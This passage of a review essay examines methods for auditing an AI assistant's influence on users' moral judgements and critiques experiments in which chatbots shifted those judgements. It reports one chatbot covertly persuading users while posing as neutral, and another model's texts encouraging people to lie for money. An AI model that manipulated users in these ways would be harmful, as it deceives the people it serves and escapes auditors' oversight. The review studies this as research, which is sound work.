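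Process dissociation deals with this by adding a second version of each dilemma, in which the harm brings no overall benefit. In the second version of the driving case, the only place to swerve is full of children. A person who refuses to cause harm and a person who wants the best outcome will both reject swerving, so researchers call this version congruent. They call the first version incongruent because the two inclinations conflict.

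Let C be the share of congruent dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and I the share of incongruent ones. The model assumes that she answers by outcomes with probability U. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm with probability D:

C = U + (1 − U) × D

I = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and rearranging the second gives D:

U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

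Someone who rejects 80 per cent of the congruent harms and 50 per cent of the incongruent ones has a U of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and a D of 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71.

The second set of dilemmas can reveal changes that don't affect the traditional score. Suppose a man rejects half the harms in both versions before talking with an assistant, so his U is 0 and his D is 0.5. Afterwards he rejects every congruent harm and still rejects half the incongruent ones. His U has risen to 0.5 and his D to 1, but his traditional score has not changed, because it uses only the incongruent dilemmas.

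The utilitarian score (U) and the deontological score (D) can respond to different things. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) reports experiments in which giving people an extra mental task lowered U but not D, and encouraging empathy raised D but not U. Ludwig and colleagues cite an analysis of 40 studies in which the correlation between the scores was only 0.10.

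However, the formula for D contains U, so one change in behaviour can move both. If the woman with rates of 80 and 50 per cent starts rejecting only 30 per cent of the incongruent harms, her U rises to 0.50 and her D falls to 0.60. An auditor should not report these as two separate effects.

Conway (2024), in *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, describes the scores researchers often call "utilitarian" and "deontological" as patterns of responding, not philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms. Ludwig and colleagues add that the deontological score, D, can reflect an emotional aversion to harm or a considered moral principle. If an assistant raises its users' D scores, they may have learned to respect people's rights or only become more squeamish about harm.

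The scores are also imprecise for individuals. The usual set has ten dilemmas of each type, so a single changed answer moves C or I by 0.1. If the woman in the example answered each dilemma as an independent draw, her measured U would typically differ from the true 0.30 by about 0.2. The average for 100 similar people would typically be off by about 0.02. Process dissociation can therefore help show that an assistant changed a group, but it is a poor way to show that the assistant changed a particular user.

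### People without a score

A person who rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one has a U of 1. Her D is undefined (0 / 0) because D describes what she does when outcomes don't decide her answer, which never happens.

Lyu and colleagues therefore excluded one fully utilitarian participant from their first experiment and four from their second. The participant in the first experiment gave the utilitarian answers two weeks after talking with a chatbot, and the four in the second gave theirs after random assignment. Five people are too few to overturn the results, but excluding participants in this way could mislead an auditor.

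Suppose 100 users all start with a U of 0.30. An assistant turns five of them into perfect outcome-maximisers, with a U of 1, and doesn't change the rest. The average U rises by (5 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.035. If the auditor drops those five, the average change is zero, because the auditor has discarded everyone the assistant changed. The remaining users may also no longer be comparable with the control group, even though users were assigned at random.

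The auditor can avoid most of this. U has a value for everyone, so nobody needs to be dropped from that analysis. For D, the auditor can publish how many people in each group have no score, along with the raw rejection rates.

D is also unstable near this limit. Someone who rejects all ten congruent harms and one of the ten incongruent ones has a U of 0.9 and a D of 1, the highest possible score for rejecting harm, although she accepts the other nine incongruent ones. If she changes one answer in each set, so that she rejects nine congruent harms and no incongruent ones, her U is still 0.9 but her D is 0.

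### Criticisms of the dilemmas

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, dispute that people who accept sacrifices do so out of concern for the greater good. One reason for doubt is that people with antisocial traits, such as psychopathy, tend to accept more sacrifices.

Paul Conway answers this in a debate with Guy Kahane in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. Process dissociation shows that people high in psychopathy have a low D and, to a lesser extent, a low U. They accept the harm because it troubles them less, not because they care more about the outcome. People who care a lot about being moral tend to score high on both. In *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) also surveyed 273 people with postgraduate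 degrees in philosophy. The consequentialists accepted sacrifices more often than the deontologists and virtue ethicists.

This is a good defence of process dissociation, but it supports the criticism of the traditional score. An auditor who counted only accepted sacrifices could mistake callousness for concern.

Another criticism is that the dilemmas cover only a small part of utilitarianism. Kahane (2018), in *Beyond sacrificial harm*, objects that they leave out its altruistic core, impartial concern for everyone's well-being, near or far. Someone may be willing to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people but unwilling to give up any of her income for them. Conway agrees that we can learn little about the second from the first. If an assistant persuaded its users to give a tenth of their income to distant strangers, sacrificial dilemmas might not detect this enormous moral influence.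 Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, extends process dissociation to self-sacrifice, which would fill part of this gap.

The dilemmas also require people to believe that the harm will certainly work and that nothing else will. Lyu and colleagues accept that some participants may reject a sacrifice because they doubt this. An assistant that taught people to distrust convenient predictions could therefore make them look less utilitarian without changing their values. Lyu and colleagues defend the method by citing evidence that answers to dilemmas can reflect real decisions.

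Finally, Kahane doubts that these cases tell us much about ordinary moral life, where people wonder whether to keep a promise that will hurt a third party or send their children to a private school. He mentions an analysis of 100,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, few of which resembled the trolley problem. Conway replies that hospital managers, judges, police officers and parents who punish a child all cause harm for a larger benefit.

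Conway is right that such trade-offs are common, but he studies the dilemmas mainly because they reveal how people make decisions. An auditor wants to know what an assistant has changed, so the questions should resemble the ones users bring to it, which rarely involve choosing whom a vehicle should hit.

### Questionnaires of moral values

Moral foundations theory holds that people everywhere share a small set of moral concerns, which cultures develop in different ways. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire covered five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the questionnaire, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution). In the revised version, people rate 36 statements, six for each foundation.

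The questionnaire covers much more than process dissociation, which has only two scores and can detect a change in loyalty only if it alters someone's willingness to cause harm. But the questionnaire's list of statements is fixed too. Its loyalty statements are about countries, communities and sports teams. Parents appear under authority, in a statement that obedience to them is an important virtue, but no statement is about looking after them in old age. The woman who comes to believe that she can do her duty to her father by visiting him might therefore give the same 36 answers as before.

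The questionnaire also leaves out ritual duties. Atari and colleagues mention research among Brahmins in India, who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. The theory treats this as a matter of purity, but the questionnaire's purity statements are about chastity, virginity, sexual fetishes, natural medicine, bad language and the sacredness of the body. If an assistant persuaded a Brahmin son that the haircut didn't matter, his purity score might not change. The questionnaire would also record little about character, since none of its statements concerns courage or patience.

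General statements can also miss changes in particular judgements. Someone may still believe that people should respect authority but decide that her father's wishes should no longer determine his care. Oliver and colleagues cite research in which language models' scores on the questionnaire and the vignettes did not correlate. This may not hold for people, but an auditor should not assume that one test can replace the other.

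### Whether the same score means the same thing

An audit in several countries also needs measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying concern give the same answers wherever they live. Researchers usually describe an answer with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of concern + error

The loading is how much the answer rises as the concern gets stronger, and the intercept is the level it starts from. Suppose Egyptians and Irish people cared equally about purity, but calling the body a temple was more familiar in Egypt. The Egyptian intercept for that statement would be higher, so Egyptians would appear to care more about purity.

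Invariance has three main levels. It is configural if the same statements belong together in each country, metric if the loadings also match, and scalar if the intercepts match as well. Comparing countries' average scores requires scalar invariance, or something close to it.

The original questionnaire has a poor record on these tests. Atari and colleagues report that a study of its 20-item version in 27 countries did not find enough invariance for meaningful comparisons. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (De Buck and Pauwels, 2023) reports that 1,496 students' answers to a Dutch translation did not fit the five foundations. The 20-item version also failed a test of weak (metric) invariance between men and women. However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports support for five foundations in 30 societies, although the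 loadings differed between Western and other cultures.

The revised questionnaire does better. Atari and colleagues tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries and calculated what percentage of each foundation's intercepts differed between countries. A common rule is that up to 25 per cent is acceptable.

| Foundation | One of its statements | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---:|
| Care | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue" | 5.3% |
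| Proportionality | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money" | 11.4% |
| Authority | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" | 16.7% |
| Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income" | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon" | 24.6% |
| Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue" | 39.5% |

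Purity fails the test, and loyalty only just passes. The average purity score was 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland, but Atari and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons. Japan was the only East Asian country included, and neither India nor China took part, so the test provides little evidence of how well the questionnaire works for most Confucians or Hindus.

Later results are mixed. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, a study of trainee teachers in Ghana, found the revised version acceptable at first sight but reported many signs of fundamental problems, including scales whose items did not agree well enough with each other. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) report in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* that there was still no validated German version in March 2026, and they plan to test one on about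 1,200 people.

An audit of moral change is less affected than these numbers suggest, because it compares users with a control group in the same country. If an assistant strengthens people's concern for purity by 0.4 in both Egypt and Ireland, the different intercepts cancel out when the auditor subtracts the control group's score. Different loadings would still distort the comparison, because with a loading of 1 in Egypt and 0.5 in Ireland, the same effect would show up as 0.4 in Egypt and 0.2 in Ireland. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, a study of motivation in three countries, likewise notes that metric invariance is enough for comparisons based on difference scores. In the revised questionnaire, only 2.6 per cent of the loadings for purity differed, and none of those for the other five foundations did.

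The assistant's users must also read the statements the same way the control group does. After a long talk about dementia, "obedience to parents" may remind a user of a confused father who refuses his medicine, when earlier it suggested a strict one. Her answer could then change because the statement now means something different to her.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that requiring invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology. An auditor can avoid part of this dispute by reporting each country's effect separately and not ranking the countries. But an auditor who issues a certificate with one margin for several countries has to assume that a point on the scale means roughly the same thing in each.

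### Policy opinions and conduct

Questions about policy are closer to decisions that people face. Lyu and colleagues asked participants about 11 proposals, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each proposal and how likely they were to vote for it.

Answers to policy questions combine moral views with beliefs about facts. A woman may oppose mandatory vaccination because she thinks the vaccine is dangerous. If an assistant corrects her, she may come to support the policy without changing her values. Wording also affects the answers. Lyu and colleagues presented every proposal as a new policy, so a participant who became warier of change in general would seem to turn against all 11. An auditor could check for this by describing some policies as existing laws that the government wants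 to repeal.

Intending to vote for something is also easier than acting on it. An auditor can measure conduct by, for example, giving people £10 and letting them keep it or donate part of it to a charity for carers. People may try to appear generous to please a researcher, but this costs them more when the money is real.

A donation doesn't reveal its motive, however, and the choice of charity itself involves a moral view. A daughter who keeps the £10 for her father's medicine may be acting on a stronger sense of duty than a stranger who donates it. Small donations may also be poor predictors of large sacrifices. The auditor could ask participants how often they visited their parents in the following month. That is much closer to the question, but the results would depend on participants' honesty and memory.

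### Later answers and new cases

An answer given immediately after a conversation may reflect politeness or a passing mood. Lyu and colleagues therefore presented their 20 dilemmas again two weeks later. But participants had discussed each of these dilemmas with the chatbot, so they might have remembered their earlier decisions.

To find out whether a change extends further, the auditor needs cases the assistant never discussed. Suppose the assistant told the woman that a promise to her father might lapse if keeping it would ruin two lives. The auditor could ask her about a promise to a friend, or about a soldier who promised to return to his village. The influence is narrow if only her view of care homes has changed, but if she now thinks promises in general are less binding, it will affect many of her other decisions. The policy questions served this purpose in the second experiment by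 Lyu and colleagues, since the chatbots had discussed only the dilemmas.

Delaying the follow-up gives participants time to drop out. Of the 160 people who joined the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 34 did not complete all three sessions. If people who found the conversations upsetting are more likely to leave, the follow-up will miss some of those the system affected most.

### Combining the instruments

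An auditor can depend less on any one theory by using several instruments together. A reasonable set for the care-home assistant would include:

- ratings of how wrong and how admirable various acts are, with cases written by people from several moral traditions
- process dissociation dilemmas, with some about self-sacrifice
- the revised questionnaire of moral foundations
- policy questions, half of them worded as repeals
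- a costly choice and a record of visits
- an open question, such as "What do you owe your father, and why?"

Half the cases would be ones that the assistant had not discussed, and everyone would answer again some weeks later.

The open-ended question is most useful for detecting changes that nobody anticipated. It could reveal that someone had moved from keeping a deal to acting out of affection, or that a son had stopped thinking of himself as responsible for his father's funeral rites. People from the relevant traditions would have to sort the answers without knowing who had used the assistant. They would sometimes disagree, and the auditor should publish how often.

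All this is expensive. By Lakens's calculation, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations requires 429 people per group. One group of users and two control groups in each of five countries would come to 6,435 people. At the £6 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid, 90 minutes each would cost about £58,000, not including translation or coding. With the same dropout rate as in their first experiment, the auditor would have to recruit nearly 8,200 people to finish with 6,435. A large AI company could easily afford this once, but might be unwilling to repeat it for every new version of its model.

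The statistical problem is harder to avoid. Suppose the set produces 26 scores and the assistant affects none of them. If the scores were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 per cent. Atari and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in six simultaneous tests by applying a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 26 scores, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the auditor would need roughly twice as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

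Choosing one or two main scores in advance keeps the statistics manageable, but the verdict depends mostly on the theory behind those scores. If the auditor chooses U and D, a large change in filial duty might appear only in the other results and could not affect whether the assistant passes.

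## Experiments on AI's influence on moral judgement

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, researchers began testing whether chatbots change people's moral judgements. Most have measured the effect of a model arguing for one side, which indicates how much influence a model can have. There is much less evidence about how much ordinary assistants influence their users.

### The first trolley experiments

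For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed one to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged one of two trolley problems. In the switch version, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the bridge version, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger onto the track.

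People who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often in both versions, whether they thought ChatGPT or a human moral adviser had written the argument. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements participants said they would have made on their own also leaned towards the advice they had read. Krügel and colleagues conclude that users underestimate the advice's influence.

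The analysis covers only the 767 people (41 per cent) who could later say who had advised them and whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance, but it probably inflates the estimated effect, since people who skimmed the advice and ignored it would tend to fail the check. If the advice had no effect on the people left out, the average effect across all participants would be about two fifths as large. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice, the arguments against it or both changed people's minds.

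*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a comparison group of 111 Japanese participants who received no advice. Of these, 50.5 per cent approved of pulling the switch and 22.5 per cent of pushing the stranger. In a second survey, other people read advice that GPT-4 had written for one side. The advice shifted judgements in the switch version but had no significant effect in the bridge version (p = 0.306). Ikeda suggests that judgements based on negative emotions are harder to influence.

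The American experiment would suggest the opposite, since the advice clearly worked on the bridge version there. Ikeda's experiment could have missed an effect because each group had only about 110 people. The people without advice also answered in a separate survey several weeks before the others, so random assignment did not make the groups comparable.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

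A longer conversation gives a model more opportunity to change someone's mind. Lyu and colleagues gave one GPT-4o chatbot deontological principles and another utilitarian principles. In their first experiment, 124 people answered 20 sacrificial dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before answering it again, with about 49 exchanges per person. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

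The researchers used process dissociation to calculate a deontological score (D) and a utilitarian score (U) for each person. In the table of averages below, one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deontological | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
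| Utilitarian | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles by more than 0.8 and did not significantly change the other. Two weeks later, people had kept about 72 per cent of the rise in D and 81 per cent of the rise in U.

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but the difference between the two groups shrank more than these percentages indicate. It fell from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations for D and from 0.98 to 0.73 for U. They also suggest that utilitarian influence lasts longer, because the later fall in D was significant (p = 0.017) and the fall in U was not (p = 0.116). But D fell by 0.23 and U by 0.16, and that difference is too small to support their conclusion without a direct test.

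In the second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or answered them without AI. Compared with the group without AI, the deontological chatbot raised D by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered U by 0.75, so its influence was less selective than in the first experiment. The utilitarian chatbot raised U by 0.67 and had no significant effect on D. These effects are large, but people answered each dilemma immediately after discussing it with the chatbot, when its influence was probably strongest.

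### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment also tested whether the influence reached political opinions. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues looked for a chain in which the chatbot changes someone's D or U, and that score then changes her view of the policy. The result is called an indirect effect, and it multiplies the two links:

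indirect effect = (chatbot's effect on the score) × (change in agreement per unit of the score)

The deontological chatbot had an indirect effect, through D, of −0.52 points on agreement with a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion, measured on a seven-point scale. The chatbot raised D by 0.63 units compared with the control group, so each additional unit of D was associated with about 0.8 points less agreement.

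The deontological chatbot had significant negative indirect effects on agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and on the intention to vote for all 11, while the utilitarian chatbot had none. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. In their view, people who think in terms of rules prefer to leave things as they are because they worry about taking part in a wrong, and endorsing a new policy feels like doing so. People who think in terms of outcomes may expect different outcomes from the same policy, and so reach different conclusions about it.

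An audit of political neutrality could easily miss a moral influence like this, even a strong one. Through D, the deontological chatbot reduced support for banning private guns and for free choice on abortion. But it also reduced support for torturing terrorists and for government surveillance. These changes would partly cancel out on a left-right scale.

However, random assignment supports only the first step, the effect on D. Religious people, for example, may be more likely both to reject harm in the dilemmas and to oppose abortion. The calculation would then produce an indirect effect even if raising a person's D didn't change her view of abortion. An auditor should start with the total difference between the groups' policy ratings, which doesn't depend on assuming that D and policy views have no shared cause.

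Several of the results are also fragile. The interval for agreement with the gun ban ran from −0.45 to −0.0003, barely excluding zero, and with 22 outcomes, a few such results could be due to chance. General wariness of new policies is another possible explanation.

### The design paradox

Lyu and colleagues call their broader conclusion a design paradox. Developers give models moral principles to constrain what the models do. But a model that keeps using those principles to explain its answers may pass them on to its users, so an attempt to make a machine ethical can become what the researchers call "moral engineering". They ask who should choose the principles, and whether a model should adapt to each user's ethical framework instead.

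Omitting the principles or adapting them to the user would not avoid the problem. A model without written principles still picks up moral leanings from its training text, and nobody has chosen or published those leanings. A model that adapted to each user might strengthen whatever that person already believed.

The paradox may, however, apply only to models that argue from their principles. The two chatbots discussed 20 dilemmas at length from a single theory. The experiments did not include a model that follows its principles without discussing them, for instance by refusing to help forge a will. If the influence comes from the explanations, a developer could give a model firm principles for its own conduct and still have it explain several outlooks to anyone who asks for moral advice. Researchers could test this by giving two chatbots the same principles and instructing only one to argue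 from them.

### A chatbot that opposed each first rating

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues tried to shift people's moral judgements in both directions. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, aged 23 on average, to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him.

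After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and covertly tried to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5 or raise it if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four acts, a control chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

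The persuasive chatbot's hidden instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing. To make people more lenient, it was told to raise points such as the pressure on the wrongdoer or whether the harm could be undone, and to make them stricter, it was told to raise irreversible harm and the duties of a role. It was supposed to do this mainly through polite questions and comparisons, so an auditor who read a single transcript might well have thought it was neutral.

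Ratings that began low rose from 3.19 to 4.44 immediately and stood at 4.67 after two weeks. Ratings that began high fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The control ratings changed little, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Effects on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved were weak and inconsistent.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence. That doesn't follow, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like them. Asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their rating would have been a better test.

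### Regression to the mean

An experiment that uses the first rating to choose the direction of persuasion is vulnerable to regression to the mean. An extreme measurement tends to be followed by a less extreme one, because chance usually helped make the first one extreme.

Suppose a woman has no settled view of the teacher with the ruler and rates the act 4 or 6 at random whenever anyone asks. The chatbot tries to raise her rating if she first says 4 and lower it if she first says 6. Her next rating will be 5 on average in either case, so even a chatbot that had no effect would seem to have moved her an average of one point in the intended direction.

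The stable control average doesn't rule this out. It combined high and low first ratings, so it began near the middle, and decreases in the high ratings could cancel out increases in the low ones. The researchers' overall index of persuasion has the same problem. For the persuasive chatbot, a move from 4 to 5 counts as +0.25 and a move from 6 to 5 as +0.17. For the control chatbot, the first move still counts as +0.25, but the second counts as −0.17. The same two changes would therefore average 0.21 for the persuasive chatbot and 0.04 for the control.

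Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean in a supplementary analysis by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Immediately after the conversations, neither set of control ratings had changed significantly. The ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved, and they differed significantly from the controls that began on the same side of 5 (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect compared with a chat about something else, but it doesn't separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about the act for five more minutes.

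The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. The researchers compared the second ratings with the third, given two weeks later. The high control ratings fell over that time (p = 0.005), which they attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. They take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted. But the fall in the control ratings narrowed the gap between the two groups, and if the gap closed completely, none of the chatbot's effect remained. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the third in persuaded and control ratings that began on the same side of the scale.

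The supplementary test for ratings that began low was not significant (p = 0.120) and involved only about 20 people. The supplement describes the persuaded ratings in this group as falling further, although they rose from 4.44 to 4.67 in the main results.

A rough calculation shows how much regression could explain. The first ratings of the people who returned averaged 6.06. If ratings two weeks apart have a correlation of r, and nothing else changes, then:

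expected later rating = 6.06 + r × (first rating − 6.06)

With r = 0.5, ratings that began at 7.48 would fall to 6.77 and ratings that began at 3.19 would rise to 4.63. The observed averages were 6.81 and 4.67. The real correlation may be higher, which would leave more of the change attributable to the chatbot, and the formula treats all eight acts as alike. Still, regression to the mean alone could have produced follow-up results very close to the published ones.

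The published effect sizes are also wrong, or at least not Cohen's d in any usual sense. The abstract gives the largest effect at follow-up as 2.069 and the text gives it as 2.269, but neither fits the rest of the data. When the same people give two ratings, d is commonly calculated as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The low ratings had risen by 1.48 points at follow-up, with a p-value of 0.008. With 26 people, either value of d would have given a far smaller p-value.

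Dividing 1.48 by 2.269 gives 0.65, which does fit the published p-value once one allows for the correction for multiple tests. The number reported as d therefore seems to be the standard deviation of the changes, which belongs in the denominator. The same correction works for the other effects among the 26 people who had ratings on both sides:

| Direction | When | Average change | Published d | Recalculated d |
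|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stricter | Immediately | +1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter | Two weeks later | +1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| More lenient | Immediately | −0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| More lenient | Two weeks later | −0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

The abstract's statement that the effect grew stronger over two weeks relies on the published values. The recalculated values fell slightly in both directions, and the average ratings did not change significantly between the second and third measurements. No replication of this experiment, or of those by Lyu and colleagues, appears to have been published.

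### AI advisers and human advisers

An assistant may add little influence beyond a human baseline if advice from humans influences people equally. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg dissertation, compares AI and human advice in four studies. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, considered nine dilemmas. One group got no advice. The others read a few sentences of advice recommending either the deontological or the utilitarian option, and thought the advice came from either an AI or a human moral expert.

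Deontological advice raised the odds of choosing the deontological option by 75 per cent when people thought an AI had given it, and by 78 per cent when they thought a human had. On a typical dilemma, this is a rise in the share of people choosing that option from about 42 to 56 per cent. Utilitarian advice had no significant effect, whether people thought it came from an AI or a human.

This doesn't establish that deontological ideas are more persuasive in general, because the utilitarian chatbot in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues was very effective. A long discussion may persuade people when a few sentences don't. Wolff's average also includes two non-moral choices, one of them between a train and a bus, so it measures something broader than influence on moral judgement.

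The later studies covered everyday moral conflicts, contradictory advice, and people who had already made a decision. None found a meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. When the two disagreed, people relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. Wolff concludes that people use advice as a shortcut, whether it comes from an AI or a human.

In the first study, however, ChatGPT had written all the advice, and only the label differed. The near-identical results show that people didn't discount advice because it was attributed to a machine, but not that a machine advises as persuasively as a person. No expert in the experiment knew the participants or could answer their questions, so the design cannot measure the influence of someone who knows them and can talk with them, such as a sister.

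Comparisons of AI advice with advice written by people have had mixed results. In the honesty experiment described below, the two had about the same effect. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested financial rather than moral decisions, with participants choosing between two funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced good choices by almost 30 percentage points, and advice from people with a financial incentive to promote a fund was significantly less effective than the chatbot's.

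### Advice and honest conduct

The experiments described above measured what people said about hypothetical cases. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured how people behaved with money at stake. Its 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. Higher reports earned more, up to £3 for a six, though only one participant in ten received this money. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports from a large group would average about 3.5.

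Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Other people had written some of these texts, and GPT-J, a small open-source language model trained further on the human texts, had generated the rest. These are the averages for people who did not know which kind they were reading:

| Advice | Average report |
|---|---:|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI, for dishonesty | 4.59 |
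| Human, for dishonesty | 4.58 |
| AI, for honesty | 4.00 |
| Human, for honesty | 3.92 |

People lied a little without any advice. The AI's advice to lie more than doubled the average excess over 3.5, an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The advice was just as effective when participants knew that an AI had generated it, so disclosure gave no protection, although European rules and many ethics guidelines rely on it.

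Among people who knew the source of the advice, those who had read advice encouraging dishonesty also judged false reporting more justifiable, rating it 41 out of 100, compared with 28 for those who had read advice encouraging honesty. They gave these ratings after reporting their die rolls, so some may have been excusing their own false reports.

The AI's advice for honesty had no detectable effect, and the data also give evidence that any effect was small in standard deviations. The 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.17, so the advice would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. Because there was little dishonesty to remove, however, the same interval is compatible with the advice having eliminated nearly half of the average excess, which a buyer might consider important. A margin in standard deviations can therefore be too generous when the problem is small.

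The participants could not distinguish GPT-J's texts from human ones, guessing correctly 49.9 per cent of the time. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), which used more recent material, people identified the source of moral and other justifications more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. Knowing the source did not affect participants' honesty, so better detection might not reduce the texts' influence.

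An assistant can also affect users' honesty without giving advice. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed a machine to do a task on which cheating paid. They requested more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do. An auditor who tested only conversations would miss this effect, which may matter more as assistants increasingly act for their users.

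### What an ordinary assistant does by default

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose in advance which side the AI would take. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to change people's ratings. Lyu and colleagues gave each of their chatbots one moral theory. Ikeda and Wolff had models write advice for each option, and Leib and colleagues trained GPT-J on advice for honesty or for dishonesty. Landes, Francis and Everett also chose the direction of the advice in their experiments. These results matter to an auditor who wants to know what a developer, an advertiser or a government could do with a model, but they don't show what happens when someone asks a standard assistant about her father's care.

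The 2023 trolley experiment comes closest to measuring ChatGPT's average effect, because ChatGPT took its positions without instructions. But the researchers selected equal numbers of answers on each side, and participants read a fixed answer instead of asking their own question. Estimating the average effect would also require knowing how often ChatGPT argued for each side.

Suppose an argument for the sacrifice raises approval by ten percentage points and one against it lowers approval by ten. If the assistant argues each side half the time, its average effect is zero, even though every answer influences its readers. If a later version always argues against the sacrifice, approval falls by ten points. Krügel and colleagues regard consistency as an uncontroversial requirement for a moral adviser, and Wolff cites research suggesting that recent models are more consistent. Greater consistency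 could make a model a better adviser and increase its average moral influence.

There is better evidence about the influence of models' default behaviour in politics. In DeliberationBench, models that were not told to persuade still changed people's opinions on policy. Ordinary assistants may therefore have some moral influence too, but its size and direction are unknown. A standard assistant that presents several views might change people's views much less than a chatbot built to argue for one, and it might also change them in ways nobody intended.

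### The missing experiment

An experiment on ordinary assistants would let people use the products as the public gets them, with no added hidden instructions. Participants would ask moral questions in their own words, because the wording affects the answer. In each of several countries, researchers would randomly assign people to use the assistant, look into the questions any other way they liked, or only answer a questionnaire.

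The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) is a useful precedent, although it tested cognitive biases, not moral judgement. It randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to four groups. One got no AI advice, one had to click to see it, one saw it automatically, and one saw advice that encouraged reflection. The effects depended on how the advice was offered and which bias was tested. A similar experiment on moral judgement could separate the influence of an assistant that people choose to consult from that of one that offers advice unasked.

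The researchers could use the instruments proposed earlier for the care-home assistant, add cases about work and money, and question everyone before and after the experiment. To avoid the problem in the Hong Kong study, they must keep the first rating from affecting what the assistant does, and they should compare strict users with equally strict members of the control groups. They should also keep everyone in the analysis, including people who skimmed the answers.

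The researchers would have to publish the margin before the first participant started. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, for which Lakens gives 1,713 people per group, an experiment with three groups in each of five countries would need 25,695 people. Adjusting for participants' first ratings would reduce this number, because they predict much of the variation in later ratings. If the correlation between first and later ratings were 0.7, the experiment would need about 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent as many people, or roughly 13,100.

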